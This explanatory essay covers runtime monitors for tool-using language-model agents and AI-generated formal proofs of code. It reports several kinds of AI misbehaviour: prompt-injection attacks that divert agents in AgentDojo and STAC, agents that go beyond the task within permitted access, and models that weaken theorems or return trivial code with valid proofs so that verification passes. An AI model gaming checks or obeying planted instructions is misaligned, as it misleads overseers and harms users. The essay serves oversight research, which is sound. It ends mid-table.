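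## Can violation traces help people oversee language-model agents?

Nobody can verify a whole language model, but an agent built on one changes files, accounts and databases only by calling tools. A tool call is a request in a fixed format, such as "delete report.doc" or "send 200 euros to this account", which ordinary software then carries out. The software can record every call and its result, producing a trace that a runtime monitor can check. This trace contains named actions and objects instead of the measurements found in a physical system's log, so the rules differ slightly.

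### One rule and one log

Suppose the rule is "no deletion without earlier approval of that object". In a form that a monitor can read, this is

G ∀o (delete(o) → ◆ approved(o))

Here ∀o means "for every object o", and ◆ means "at this step or some earlier one". The LTL in the tank example can't refer back to a particular object, so monitors for agents often use first-order temporal logic, which has variables for files, accounts or people. To check this rule, the monitor only has to keep a list of approved objects.

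| Time | Event | Approved so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | agent reads draft.doc | nothing | no breach |
| 10:01 | user approves deleting draft.doc | draft.doc | no breach |
| 10:02 | agent deletes draft.doc | draft.doc | no breach |
| 10:03 | agent deletes report.doc | draft.doc | rule broken |

A person who gets this trace learns which file the agent deleted, when, and that the only approval was for a different file. A program that checked each call separately couldn't tell which of the two deletions was wrong, because that depends on the earlier approval. A looser rule that accepted any earlier approval would have allowed both deletions.

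The trace doesn't show why the agent deleted the report. The agent may have misunderstood the user, or draft.doc may have contained an instruction planted by an outsider, so an investigator would probably want to read that file next. This breach is also harder to confirm by eye than the tank's. A single reading of 4 proves that the water went above 3, but here someone has to check the whole log to confirm that it contains no approval of report.doc. Even if it contains none, somebody may have approved the deletion without the software recording it.

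### Five rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules of this kind on attacks that other researchers had already recorded. They wrote five rules, each of which requires approval before one type of risky action:

- destroying something, for example deleting a file or cancelling a booking
- switching off a protection
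- moving money
- sending information out
- operating a device or changing its settings.

A program sorted the tools into these types by words in their names, such as "delete" or "transfer". The logs came from two collections, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo contains office, travel and banking tasks in which an outsider uses text to try to divert the agent. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls in which each call looks harmless but the chain ends in harm.

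| Recorded runs | Runs on which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

Four monitoring programs, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so the verdicts follow from the rules. The last row shows the firing rate on benign runs. It is based on only 123 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 38%.

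The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is far behind current ones. Across all 22 models in AgentDojo's records, the rules caught 48% to 92% of successful attacks and flagged 17% to 35% of harmless runs. Newer agents may resist more attacks and use tools differently, so these rates might not apply to them.

Results also varied widely between tasks. In banking, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but fired on 79.2% of harmless runs, because the attacker's goal and the user's request both involve paying somebody. In travel, the rules caught only 16.5% of successful attacks and fired on 11.1% of harmless runs.

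An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes early enough. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. In 17.7% it fired at that call, and in 29.9% no rule fired. The early warnings typically came one call ahead, which may leave a person only seconds to react unless the software pauses the agent. Legitimate steps in the user's own task may have triggered some of these warnings, since the rules fire on those too.

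### What the logs leave out

All five rules are about approval, but none of AgentDojo's 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains a recorded approval. "Don't delete without approval" therefore amounts to "don't delete", and the monitor only detects risky types of action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts, so the 70.1% is not evidence that temporal logic helps.

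Six of the 483 STAC chains contain an explicit approval, but a recorded approval can be misleading. In one of the six, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes. The monitor treated the third call as an approval and reported no violation, although every STAC chain ends in harm. The four calls don't show whether a person confirmed anything.

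Software that was better at finding approvals in the text wouldn't help with AgentDojo, because the user gives one instruction at the start and has no later chance to approve a proposed action. Users can give approval during a run in τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks whose policies require the user's confirmation. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything.

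Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve facts about every event: the time, who acted, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source of the data, the approval it relies on, the session, the state before, the state after, and how far the source can be trusted. The collections they studied record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and recipient. None has real timestamps, so to test a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, the researchers had to write their own log. In it, the same export passes 12 hours after consent and fails after 48.

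These facts would help human investigators as well as monitors. After report.doc was deleted, an investigator would want to know what the file had contained and who had approved what.

The rules improved where the logs contained some relevant history. For example, an agent might read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money in two banking runs. In one run it pays a supplier who appears in the past transactions, and in the other it pays an account mentioned only in an email. The original rule fires on both runs, but a rule about payments to unknown accounts fires only on the second. In banking, this change reduced how often the payment rule fired on benign runs from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced the rule's detection rate from 79% to 70%.

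False alarms fell from 11 to six in 25 harmless runs. That sample is small, but false alarms also fell for 20 of the 22 models and didn't rise for any. The new alarm is also more useful to a reviewer, who can check "This account has never appeared in your transactions" but has very little to check in "the agent sent money." However, anyone who can tamper with a trace may be able to mislead the monitor that reads it.

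### How many alarms would a reviewer get?

Suppose an agent does 10,000 runs and 1 in 100 is a successful attack. With the five general rules, about 70 of the 100 attacks raise an alarm, as do about 2,900 (29.3%) of the 9,900 harmless runs. The reviewer gets nearly 3,000 alarms, of which about one in 42 is real. Reviewing them at 40 seconds each would take her 33 hours. If only 1 run in 1,000 were an attack, there would be seven real alarms among more than 2,900 false ones.

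Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking actions. The rules are weak even for choosing runs. A reviewer who picked runs at random would find an attack in one of every 100, and the monitor makes the search only about 2.4 times as efficient. It also misses 30 attacks.

More specific rules can do much better. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) also replayed AgentDojo runs, but with rules that specified the legitimate recipients for each task. Across 22 models, the rules cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%, a relative drop of about 70%. They wrongly blocked about 0.8% of harmless work. The table applies these rates to the same 10,000 runs.

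| Rules | Real alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Five general rules, all tasks | 70 | 2,900 |
| Five general rules, banking only | 97 | 7,800 |
| Unknown-account rule, banking only | 70 | 2,400 |
| Rules that know the legitimate recipients | 70 | 80 |

With the rules in the last row, nearly half the alarms would be real, and a person could read them all in under two hours. These figures are probably too optimistic for most organisations, because Xiao and colleagues took the legitimate recipients partly from AgentDojo's own record of what each task should change. A company has no such record for a new request. It could use address books, past payments or the user's own words instead, which would probably produce more than 80 false alarms but far fewer than 2,900.

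### When the monitor acts by itself

A monitor can also stop a bad call without waiting for a person. Four recent systems do this, but they differ in what they check and how they stop the call.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks the order of an agent's tool calls and the data they depend on. In an online shop, for example, the agent may open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C checks each call while the model is still writing it, and if the call would break a rule, it makes the model write a different one.

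Xiao and colleagues use contracts like the ones between components at Bosch. For example, a contract can assume that the policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantee that the agent never refunds more than the authorised amount. AgentLTL (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks the order, number and inputs of tool calls, and can also check whether the facts in an answer came from the tools. These checks can distinguish between two agents that give the same correct answer about a program when only one of them opened the file.

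*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) combines separate checks on place, time and text. In the main example, an agent that plans medical evacuations makes four calls. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list so that a note mentions ammunition, and sends the aircraft across. Each call is acceptable by itself, but an aircraft that carries ammunition must not display the marking. The monitor can detect the violation only by combining all three kinds of evidence.

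| System | Response to a breach | Main result | What a person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | blocks the call and makes the model write another | no breaches in customer-service tests | often nothing, though the agent may pass the case to a person |
| Contracts | blocks, redirects or escalates the call, or scores a finished log | correct refusal of forbidden tasks rose from 32% to 98% | the contract, the action, and whether the assumption or guarantee failed |
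| Multi-aspect monitor | blocks or escalates the call | simulated missions with a breach fell from 77% to 0% | the rule and the kinds of evidence behind the refusal |
| AgentLTL | scores a finished log, warns the agent or ends the run | warnings improved compliance for five of seven models | a score and a result for each rule |

The tests counted breaches of the same policies that Agent-C enforces, so its perfect record shows that the software works, but not that the rules are good. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed 80.5% of ordinary shop tasks within the rules, up from 76.5%. On 17 tasks with malicious customers, the share in which Claude did harm fell from 29% to zero.

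Contracts also barely reduced success on permitted tasks, from 91% to 90% in customer-service tests with an older Google model. When the rules were only in the model's prompt, it refused 94% of forbidden tasks, but its success on permitted ones fell to 64%. A second language model acting as judge caught 98% of forbidden tasks but let the agent complete only 24% of permitted ones. So a formal rule can be both stricter and less obstructive than a model's judgement, at least when the organisation already has a precise procedure.

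The evacuation monitor stopped every breach in 400 simulated missions, but the agent delivered the patient's record in only 85% of them, compared with 100% without the monitor. In the other 60 missions, the agent couldn't reach any permitted medical facility. Refusal was correct in those cases, but a person would have to find another solution and would need to know quickly that the agent had given up. The evidence is limited because the same researchers designed the rules and the attacks, and the text check is just a fixed list of words.

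Stopping an agent can reduce its compliance with the rules. Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways for a monitor to respond when an agent breaks a rule. In one, the monitor blocks the call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it. In the other, the monitor ends the run after the agent repeatedly breaks the same rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an average compliance score of 0.60 without intervention, 0.87 with warnings and 0.53 when the monitor could end the run. Ending the run was the worst option for four of the seven models. Warnings slightly lowered the scores of two models that already did well.

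These tests used artificial arithmetic tools, so stopping a run did no harm. In real work, stopping halfway can do harm, for example if the agent has taken a customer's money but hasn't yet booked the ticket. Elkoussy and Perez say that the right response depends on the use, and may be to undo the earlier steps or bring in a person. They also leave open how well people can write such rules.

### What remains after a blocked call?

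The messages from these systems are mostly for the agent. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the agent learns that the system rejected a refund and that it should check the policy first, which it can do immediately. An overseer who reads the message learns which step the agent skipped, but not why or whether it often tries to skip that step.

Agent-C may give her even less information, because its trace contains only calls that obey the rules. Unless somebody also saves the rejected calls, an agent that tried ten times to open a stranger's order could leave the same record of tool use as one that never tried. The order is safe either way, but anyone deciding whether to keep using the agent would want to know about the attempts.

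*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) therefore separates attempts from effects. Suppose the software had blocked the deletion of report.doc at 10:03, the user had approved it at 10:05, and the agent had then tried again. A monitor for the rule "never request an unapproved deletion" would still report a violation because of the first attempt. If the software blocked every call while any rule was violated, it would also block the second, now-approved deletion. A gate should instead check whether the current call is acceptable given what has actually happened, and a separate audit record should keep the failed attempt.

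Ferrando also proves that a gate prevents harm if every effect passes through it, it rejects every unsafe call, and a monitor failure blocks the call. Checks and effects must also happen one at a time, so that nothing changes between the check and the action. A monitor that sees a call only after the tool has run can help an investigator, but it can't prevent that call.

Recording every breach creates a different problem, because some breaches hardly matter. Xiao and colleagues scored customer-service runs in which Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, had achieved the right outcome. In 97% to 99% of these runs, the model broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. An overseer who received all these traces would soon stop reading them, and might miss one in which the agent had skipped a safety check. AgentLTL gives each rule a weight, so a system could show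 the serious breaches first if someone has chosen sensible weights.

### Do people make good use of traces?

The evaluations of these four monitors measure agents' behavior and don't test what people learn from the reports. Studies of approval requests give some idea of what to expect, and the results for ordinary requests are discouraging. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, most requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read such requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

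*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these cases, and the request for approval was uninformative in 31; some cases involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. People who dismiss hundreds of requests in a session would probably treat 3,000 alarms much the same way.

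More information seems to help people who read it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which were unsafe. In one example, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who can't see where the file came from.

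Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact tool and inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's instructions and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

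The biggest improvement came from showing people the instructions and the log. They approved far fewer unsafe requests than people who saw a short description, and only slightly fewer harmless ones. The linked statement may have helped further. In the invoice example, readers learn from it that the attachment came from raw rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor, but they must judge for themselves whether this breaks the instructions. After statistical adjustment, people with the statement approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people with the log alone, but the plausible range is from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

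The statement made no difference when the violation depended on several linked steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each display. Readers most need help with these cases, but 30 decisions are too few to be conclusive.

These error rates worsen the result of the earlier alarm calculation. If the reviewer handled each alarm as an approval request and did as well as the people with the time-ordered log, she would approve about 23 of the 70 real attacks and turn down about 360 harmless runs. Together, the monitor and the reviewer would stop 47 of the 100 attacks. In practice she might do worse. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, but only one alarm in 42 would be a real attack, and people who rarely find anything tend to stop looking carefully.

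The statements in the experiment were also always correct. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues found that their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so in real use the reviewer would see some violating requests without a warning.

Their display didn't show whether the request broke a rule. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) describes an experiment in which people did see such verdicts. Eighteen graduate students made 1,080 judgements about whether a change to an agent would make its behaviour worse. They took a median of 95 seconds when they saw only the change, 83 seconds when they also saw three raw traces, and 61 seconds when they saw a set of rule checks and their verdicts instead of the traces. The students also agreed with one another most when they saw the rule checks, with a score of 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the traces and 0.34 for the change alone (1 would be perfect agreement).

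The paper reports that the rule checks reduced both kinds of mistake, so verdicts probably help. But the higher agreement could come from people copying the same verdict, much as the Bosch engineers could copy the conflicting guarantees from their explanation. Researchers could test understanding more fairly by including some wrong verdicts, counting how many people notice them, and asking people what the agent should have done instead.

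People may catch mistakes better by taking part in an agent's work than by reading about it afterwards. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports a study in which 16 people worked with an agent that let them inspect and change each step. They found errors that a later review would have missed, and understood the task better. This seems worth doing for an important spreadsheet, but nobody can do it for 10,000 runs. With that many runs, the realistic choice is between reading the few traces that a monitor selects and reading none.

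A monitor has no violation to report when an agent stays within the rules but does more than the user wanted, so even an attentive user gets no alarm. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that kept to the permitted workspace but went beyond the task. A trace would show the extra actions to someone who read all of it.

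## Can an agent's proofs replace reading its code?

A coding agent can produce code faster than its supervisor can read it, and a trace of the agent's tool calls won't help her much if the harm comes later, when somebody runs the program. One proposal is that the agent should prove its code safe, so that she can check the proof instead of reading the code.

### A program that arrives with its proof

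The idea is much older than coding agents. According to Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Necula coined the term "proof-carrying code" almost three decades ago. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. The receiver sets a rule, such as "the program never writes outside its own memory".
2. The producer sends a program, together with a proof that this program obeys the rule.
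3. The receiver runs a small checker, which tests whether each step of the proof is valid and whether the proof fits the program that arrived.
4. If the check succeeds, the receiver runs the program. Otherwise she rejects it.

The producer does the hard part, finding the proof, and the receiver doesn't have to trust the producer. If someone tampers with the program in transit so that it breaks the rule, no proof can pass a correct checker. As with the neural-network proofs, the checker has to be much simpler than the tool whose work it checks. The term now also covers programming languages in which people write both code and proofs.

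Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, writes that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. This approach suits language models because if the model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. The checker is usually part of a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. The length of the proof hardly matters. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe 1.6 million lines of Rocq, written with the help of AI agents, about a small operating system. They did not have to inspect the proofs, because Rocq checked them.

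### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies this to software that people already use. In a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests code by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures (fuzzing). Each fuzz test is a small program that passes its input to a library. Anthropic turned the expected results of these tests into theorems.

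EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 compiled test programs exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition a programmer writes into the code to be checked as it runs. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

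| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Code | whatever the 239 test programs run | the rest of each library |
| Input | under 64 MB | anything larger |
| Failure | crashes, memory errors, failed assertions | wrong results that no assertion catches |
| Machine | a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory | several threads, dynamically linked code, faulty hardware |

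The third row is probably the most important for a user. A library that reads dates could turn every date into 1 January 1970 without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers such faults, which break the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect.

RISC-V is a set of instructions for processors, and most laptops use a different set, x86. Proving a property of the compiled instructions means that nobody has to trust the compiler, an advantage that Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, also claims for proofs about x86 programs. But the same library compiled for a laptop is a different list of instructions, so the RISC-V proof doesn't cover it, though the proof is still good evidence that the source code is sound.

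Claude patched bugs along the way, so some of the proofs cover only the corrected code and don't apply to unpatched copies. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the number of bugs in the hundreds, all missed by earlier fuzzing. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines. A person who read one line per second without stopping would need nearly six years.

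### Twenty person-years and a few weeks

Verification used to be far slower. The usual example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's project took a few weeks.

That comparison makes the agents look better than they are. "A few weeks" is calendar time, and the project lists 15 authors, so the human effort could still exceed a person-year. The agents' theorems are also much weaker. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that the seL4 proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. Most of the library proofs only rule out crashes, although OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib,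 a compression library, follows the published standard.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich offer a fairer comparison. They verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days, including the time to build their tools. That is at most about seven person-months, even if both worked every day. They took an active part, writing prompts that contained roughly three times as much text as their paper. The theorem covers much more than crashes. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can only print "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the system ever prints anything, or that one process can't read another's data.

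Agents have also verified part of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used a team of Google DeepMind agents to prove that the compiled code of Signal's main library has properties such as authentication. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a news report that this took four weeks. The proof leaves out group chats, the phone apps and key generation, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*.

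| Project | Code | Lines of proof | Effort | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines | 200,000 | 20 person-years | code meets its full specification |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines | 1.6 million | 102 days | kernel stays intact, and certain commands print only permitted output |
| Signal | one-to-one messaging | 6.5 million | 4 weeks | secrecy and authentication |
| Libraries | 239 test programs | 180 million | a few weeks | no crash on inputs under 64 MB |

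The proof of seL4 has 23 lines for each line of code, and the proof of xv6 has about 240, probably in part because it deals with individual machine instructions. A person would still struggle to learn from an agent's proof why the code is safe.

### What does a person still have to read?

A checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. It can't tell whether the theorem is the one people need. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives an example from a project in which an AI system rewrote zlib in Lean and proved it correct. In simplified notation, the theorem is

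size(data) < 1 GiB → decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for all data and every compression level. A reviewer can skip the proof, but she has to read four other things:

1. The theorem statement. This one covers only files that the compressor itself has produced, so it gives no protection against a damaged or malicious file. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it too, given a decompressor that did the same.
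2. The assumptions. Here there is only one, the size limit. A theorem may also depend on axioms, which the checker accepts without proof, so an agent could "prove" anything by adding it as an axiom.
3. The definitions. The theorem is worthless if "compress" is not the function that people will run.
4. The trusted tools. These include the checker, any program that translates the code into Lean, and whatever runs the result. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow in the software that runs Lean programs, underneath a verified version of zlib.

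The Ethereum Foundation gives a similar list for a proof about SP1, a system that imitates a RISC-V processor. The list includes the official description of the processor, in which Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug while verifying xv6.

Tolmach and Klaus point out that if Claude translates a TypeScript program into Lean, any proof is about Claude's interpretation of the program. Claude might leave out an error case, and the proof would still pass. They prefer a mechanical translator, because correcting one of its rules corrects every translation that uses the rule. They also suggest running the original and the translation on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. Anthropic's project ran a similar test on an interpreter for part of Python, which Claude proved correct against a formal description of the language. OpenNET reports that the interpreter agreed with the standard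 one on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs. The other 850 or so all turned out to involve known edge cases.

The Signal proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. That is 0.4% of the length of the proof, but an expert would still need days to review it. The processor description is the same for every program, though, so one careful review of it can serve many projects. A proof saves the most reading when a short theorem covers a lot of code, as with "no input crashes this program". For a ten-line function, the theorem may be as long as the code, so reviewing the theorem instead may save no reading.

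### A correct proof of a useless theorem

Suppose a supervisor asks an agent for a routine that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof. The agent delivers this Lean code:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem is that, for every input list, no number in the output is larger than a later one. The theorem is true and the proof is valid, because the routine discards the input and returns an empty list, which has no numbers in the wrong order.

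The supervisor could ask for a stronger theorem, but the obvious additions aren't enough:

| Theorem about the output | Bad routine that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| It is in order. | returns an empty list |
| It is also as long as the input. | turns 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains the same values as the input, ignoring repeats. | turns 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2 |
| It is in order, and every value appears exactly as often as in the input. | none |

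The last theorem is what most people mean by sorting, although it still doesn't limit how long the routine takes. Anyone who reads the one-line routine above can see that it's wrong, but if the code were a thousand lines long, a supervisor who read only "sort_ordered: proved" wouldn't know that.

### Can agents write the theorem as well?

Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug. Their example comes from FaithformBench, a benchmark that includes deliberately false statements, such as the claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 5 × 3^2 = 45. A model trained to translate mathematics into Lean made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. All the specially trained translators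 in the benchmark made silent corrections of this kind, and those that were best at translating true statements did so most often.

The other results that Tolmach and Klaus collect are no better:

- In SysMoBench, models wrote formal descriptions of real distributed systems. These scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the actual code. When the researchers asked Claude to describe one program, it essentially reproduced the description in a well-known paper about the underlying method.
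- In a study of graduate-level mathematics, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.
- In a study of Verus, a tool for verifying programs in the Rust language, specifications by language models left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

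The sorting routine shows how the faults in the last study could arise. A requirement that the output be in order accepts wrong outputs, while a requirement that each number be larger than the one before rejects correct ones, such as 1, 1, 2.

Some developers therefore separate the theorem from the proof. In AlphaProof Code, people guide the agent that writes the specification, and the system accepts a proof only if it fits the approved version. Axiom uses automatic checks to stop its proof-writing agent from altering the theorem, and leaves the specification to human reviewers. These precautions stop an agent from weakening a theorem after approval, but they don't help if the approved theorem was already too weak. The first capture-the-flag experiment suggests that people often fail to notice when a theorem is too weak.

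### What a failed proof can show

A reviewer may learn more from a failed proof. Suppose a program searches a long list and finds the midpoint between positions a and b by computing (a + b) / 2. The largest number the program can store is 2,147,483,647, so the agent has to prove that a + b never exceeds this. The proof fails, and a solver returns the counterexample a = b = 1,500,000,000. The reviewer can run the program on these values and see the error.

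The agent has two easy ways to make the proof succeed. It can compute a + (b − a) / 2 instead, which avoids the large sum and removes the bug. Or it can add an assumption to the theorem that all positions are below one billion, which leaves the code unchanged. That assumption may be reasonable if no list will ever be that long, but the reviewer should decide. She can do this without knowing the rest of the proof if she sees the counterexample and the change to the theorem side by side.

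Without a counterexample, a failed proof is harder to interpret. The code may be wrong, the theorem may be too strong, or the agent may not have found the proof. Attempting a proof can still expose bugs. *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* reports that leading models missed bugs in ordinary code review but found them when asked to construct proofs about the same kind of code. Tolmach and Klaus think such attempts help because writing a formal model forces people and language models to spell out their assumptions. They mention an Anthropic engineer who got 16 sets of bug fixes this way from a couple of short prompts.

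Failed proofs can also test whether a theorem is strong enough. According to the report that Schneier quotes, DeepMind's researchers tried AlphaProof Code on older versions of Signal with known flaws. It identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. If the proofs had succeeded, the theorems would have been too weak to exclude known attacks. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the programs for which Claude found no proof, and a reviewer with limited time could sensibly start with those.

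## What if the specification is incomplete or wrong?

Most people who write a specification don't have a list of known flaws to test it against, like the one DeepMind had for Signal. In engineering, validation means trying to find out whether a specification captures what people want, whereas verification only checks whether the system meets the specification. A system that passes verification can still disappoint its users in at least four ways, all of which can happen with the water tank.

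Suppose the tank overflows at level 5, and the only rule is "never above 4". A controller that always switches the pump off obeys this rule. The level goes from 0 to 1, back to 0, and stays there. This controller passes model checking with a valid certificate, even though the tank supplies no water. The specification lacks a rule about supply, such as "the level is at least 2 infinitely often", written G F(level ≥ 2).

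That new rule may misstate what people need. The tank with its original controller obeys it, although the level drops to 1 in every cycle. If users need the level to stay at 2 or above once the tank has filled, the new rule has its two operators in the wrong order. The correct rule is F G(level ≥ 2), which the tank breaks.

A rule can also pass vacuously, because the situation it covers never occurs. An engineer might add an emergency cut-off rule, "when the level is 5, the pump is off at the next step", or G(level = 5 → X pump off). The tank never reaches 5, so the rule would hold even if the controller were designed to leave the pump on at that level.

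Finally, the model may differ from the world. In the model, the pump raises the level by 1 at each step. If the installed pump raises it by 2, the levels go 0, 2, 4, and then the tank overflows, because the controller still reacts one step late. The rule is right and the proof is correct, but the proof assumes a slower pump. A monitor that compared the readings with the model as well as with the rule could detect the mismatch at the second reading, since no run of the model goes from 0 to 2 in one step.

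### Why did the rule pass?

Vacuity checks look for trivial passes. They work like this:

1. Take a rule that the model checker has passed.
2. Replace one part of it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the rule harder to satisfy.
3. Run the model checker again.
4. If the rule still passes, warn the engineer that this part made no difference.
5. Repeat for the other parts.

In the emergency rule, the check replaces "the pump is off at the next step" with "false". The rule now requires that the level is never 5, and it still passes. The original rule therefore passed because the level is never 5, regardless of what the pump does.

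The check is also informative when the altered rule fails. The tank obeys the rule "when the level is 4, the pump is off". Replacing "the pump is off" with "false" turns the rule into "the level is never 4", and the model checker returns the run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 as a counterexample. The pump is off when the level reaches 4 in that run, so the engineer gets an example where the original rule applies and is obeyed.

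Chockler quotes a report by Beer and colleagues at IBM that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its environment. At least in hardware, then, checking for vacuous passes found many problems and required only some extra runs.

The check can also raise false alarms. Suppose a rule requires a car to always have a working main brake or a working backup brake, and in the model both always work. The rule still passes if either half is replaced with "false", so the check warns about both. Chockler's remedy uses a contingency, as in the Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause. If we assume the main brake has failed, the verdict depends on the backup, and vice versa, so both halves matter.

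Baier and colleagues describe vacuity and coverage as two ways to explain a positive verdict. In a coverage check, the engineer keeps the rule, changes one element of the system model and runs the model checker again. If the rule now fails, it covers that element. If it still passes, the element could be wrong without breaking the rule.

The tank's controller has six instructions, one for each level. The table shows what happens when an engineer reverses them one at a time.

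| Reversed instruction | "Never above 4" | "At least 2 again and again" |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0: pump off | passes | fails |
| Level 1: pump off | passes | passes |
| Level 2: pump off | passes | passes |
| Level 3: pump on | fails | passes |
| Level 4: pump on | passes | passes |
| Level 5: pump on | passes | passes |

With only the overflow rule, five of the six instructions are uncovered, including all those that turn the pump on, which strongly suggests that a rule about supply is missing. Adding a supply rule covers the instruction for level 0. The engineer then has to decide whether the other four are free choices or signs of more missing rules.

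Changing one element at a time can mislead when a system has backups. In Chockler's example, a request is followed by three grants, and the rule is that every request eventually gets a grant. Removing any one grant leaves two others, so the check counts all three as uncovered. The degree of responsibility is more accurate because it gives each grant a value of 1/3.

Neither check would find the wrong operator order in the supply rule, because the rule isn't vacuous and it covers an instruction. Neither would detect the stronger pump, because both use the same model as the original proof. Coverage is also limited to what the model includes. If the tank's water might be dirty but the model has no variable for cleanliness, no change to the model can show that a rule about cleanliness is missing.

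### Where did verified systems fail?

These gaps also occur in software that experts have carefully verified. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers and came with a machine-checked proof.

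| Location | Bugs | Example |
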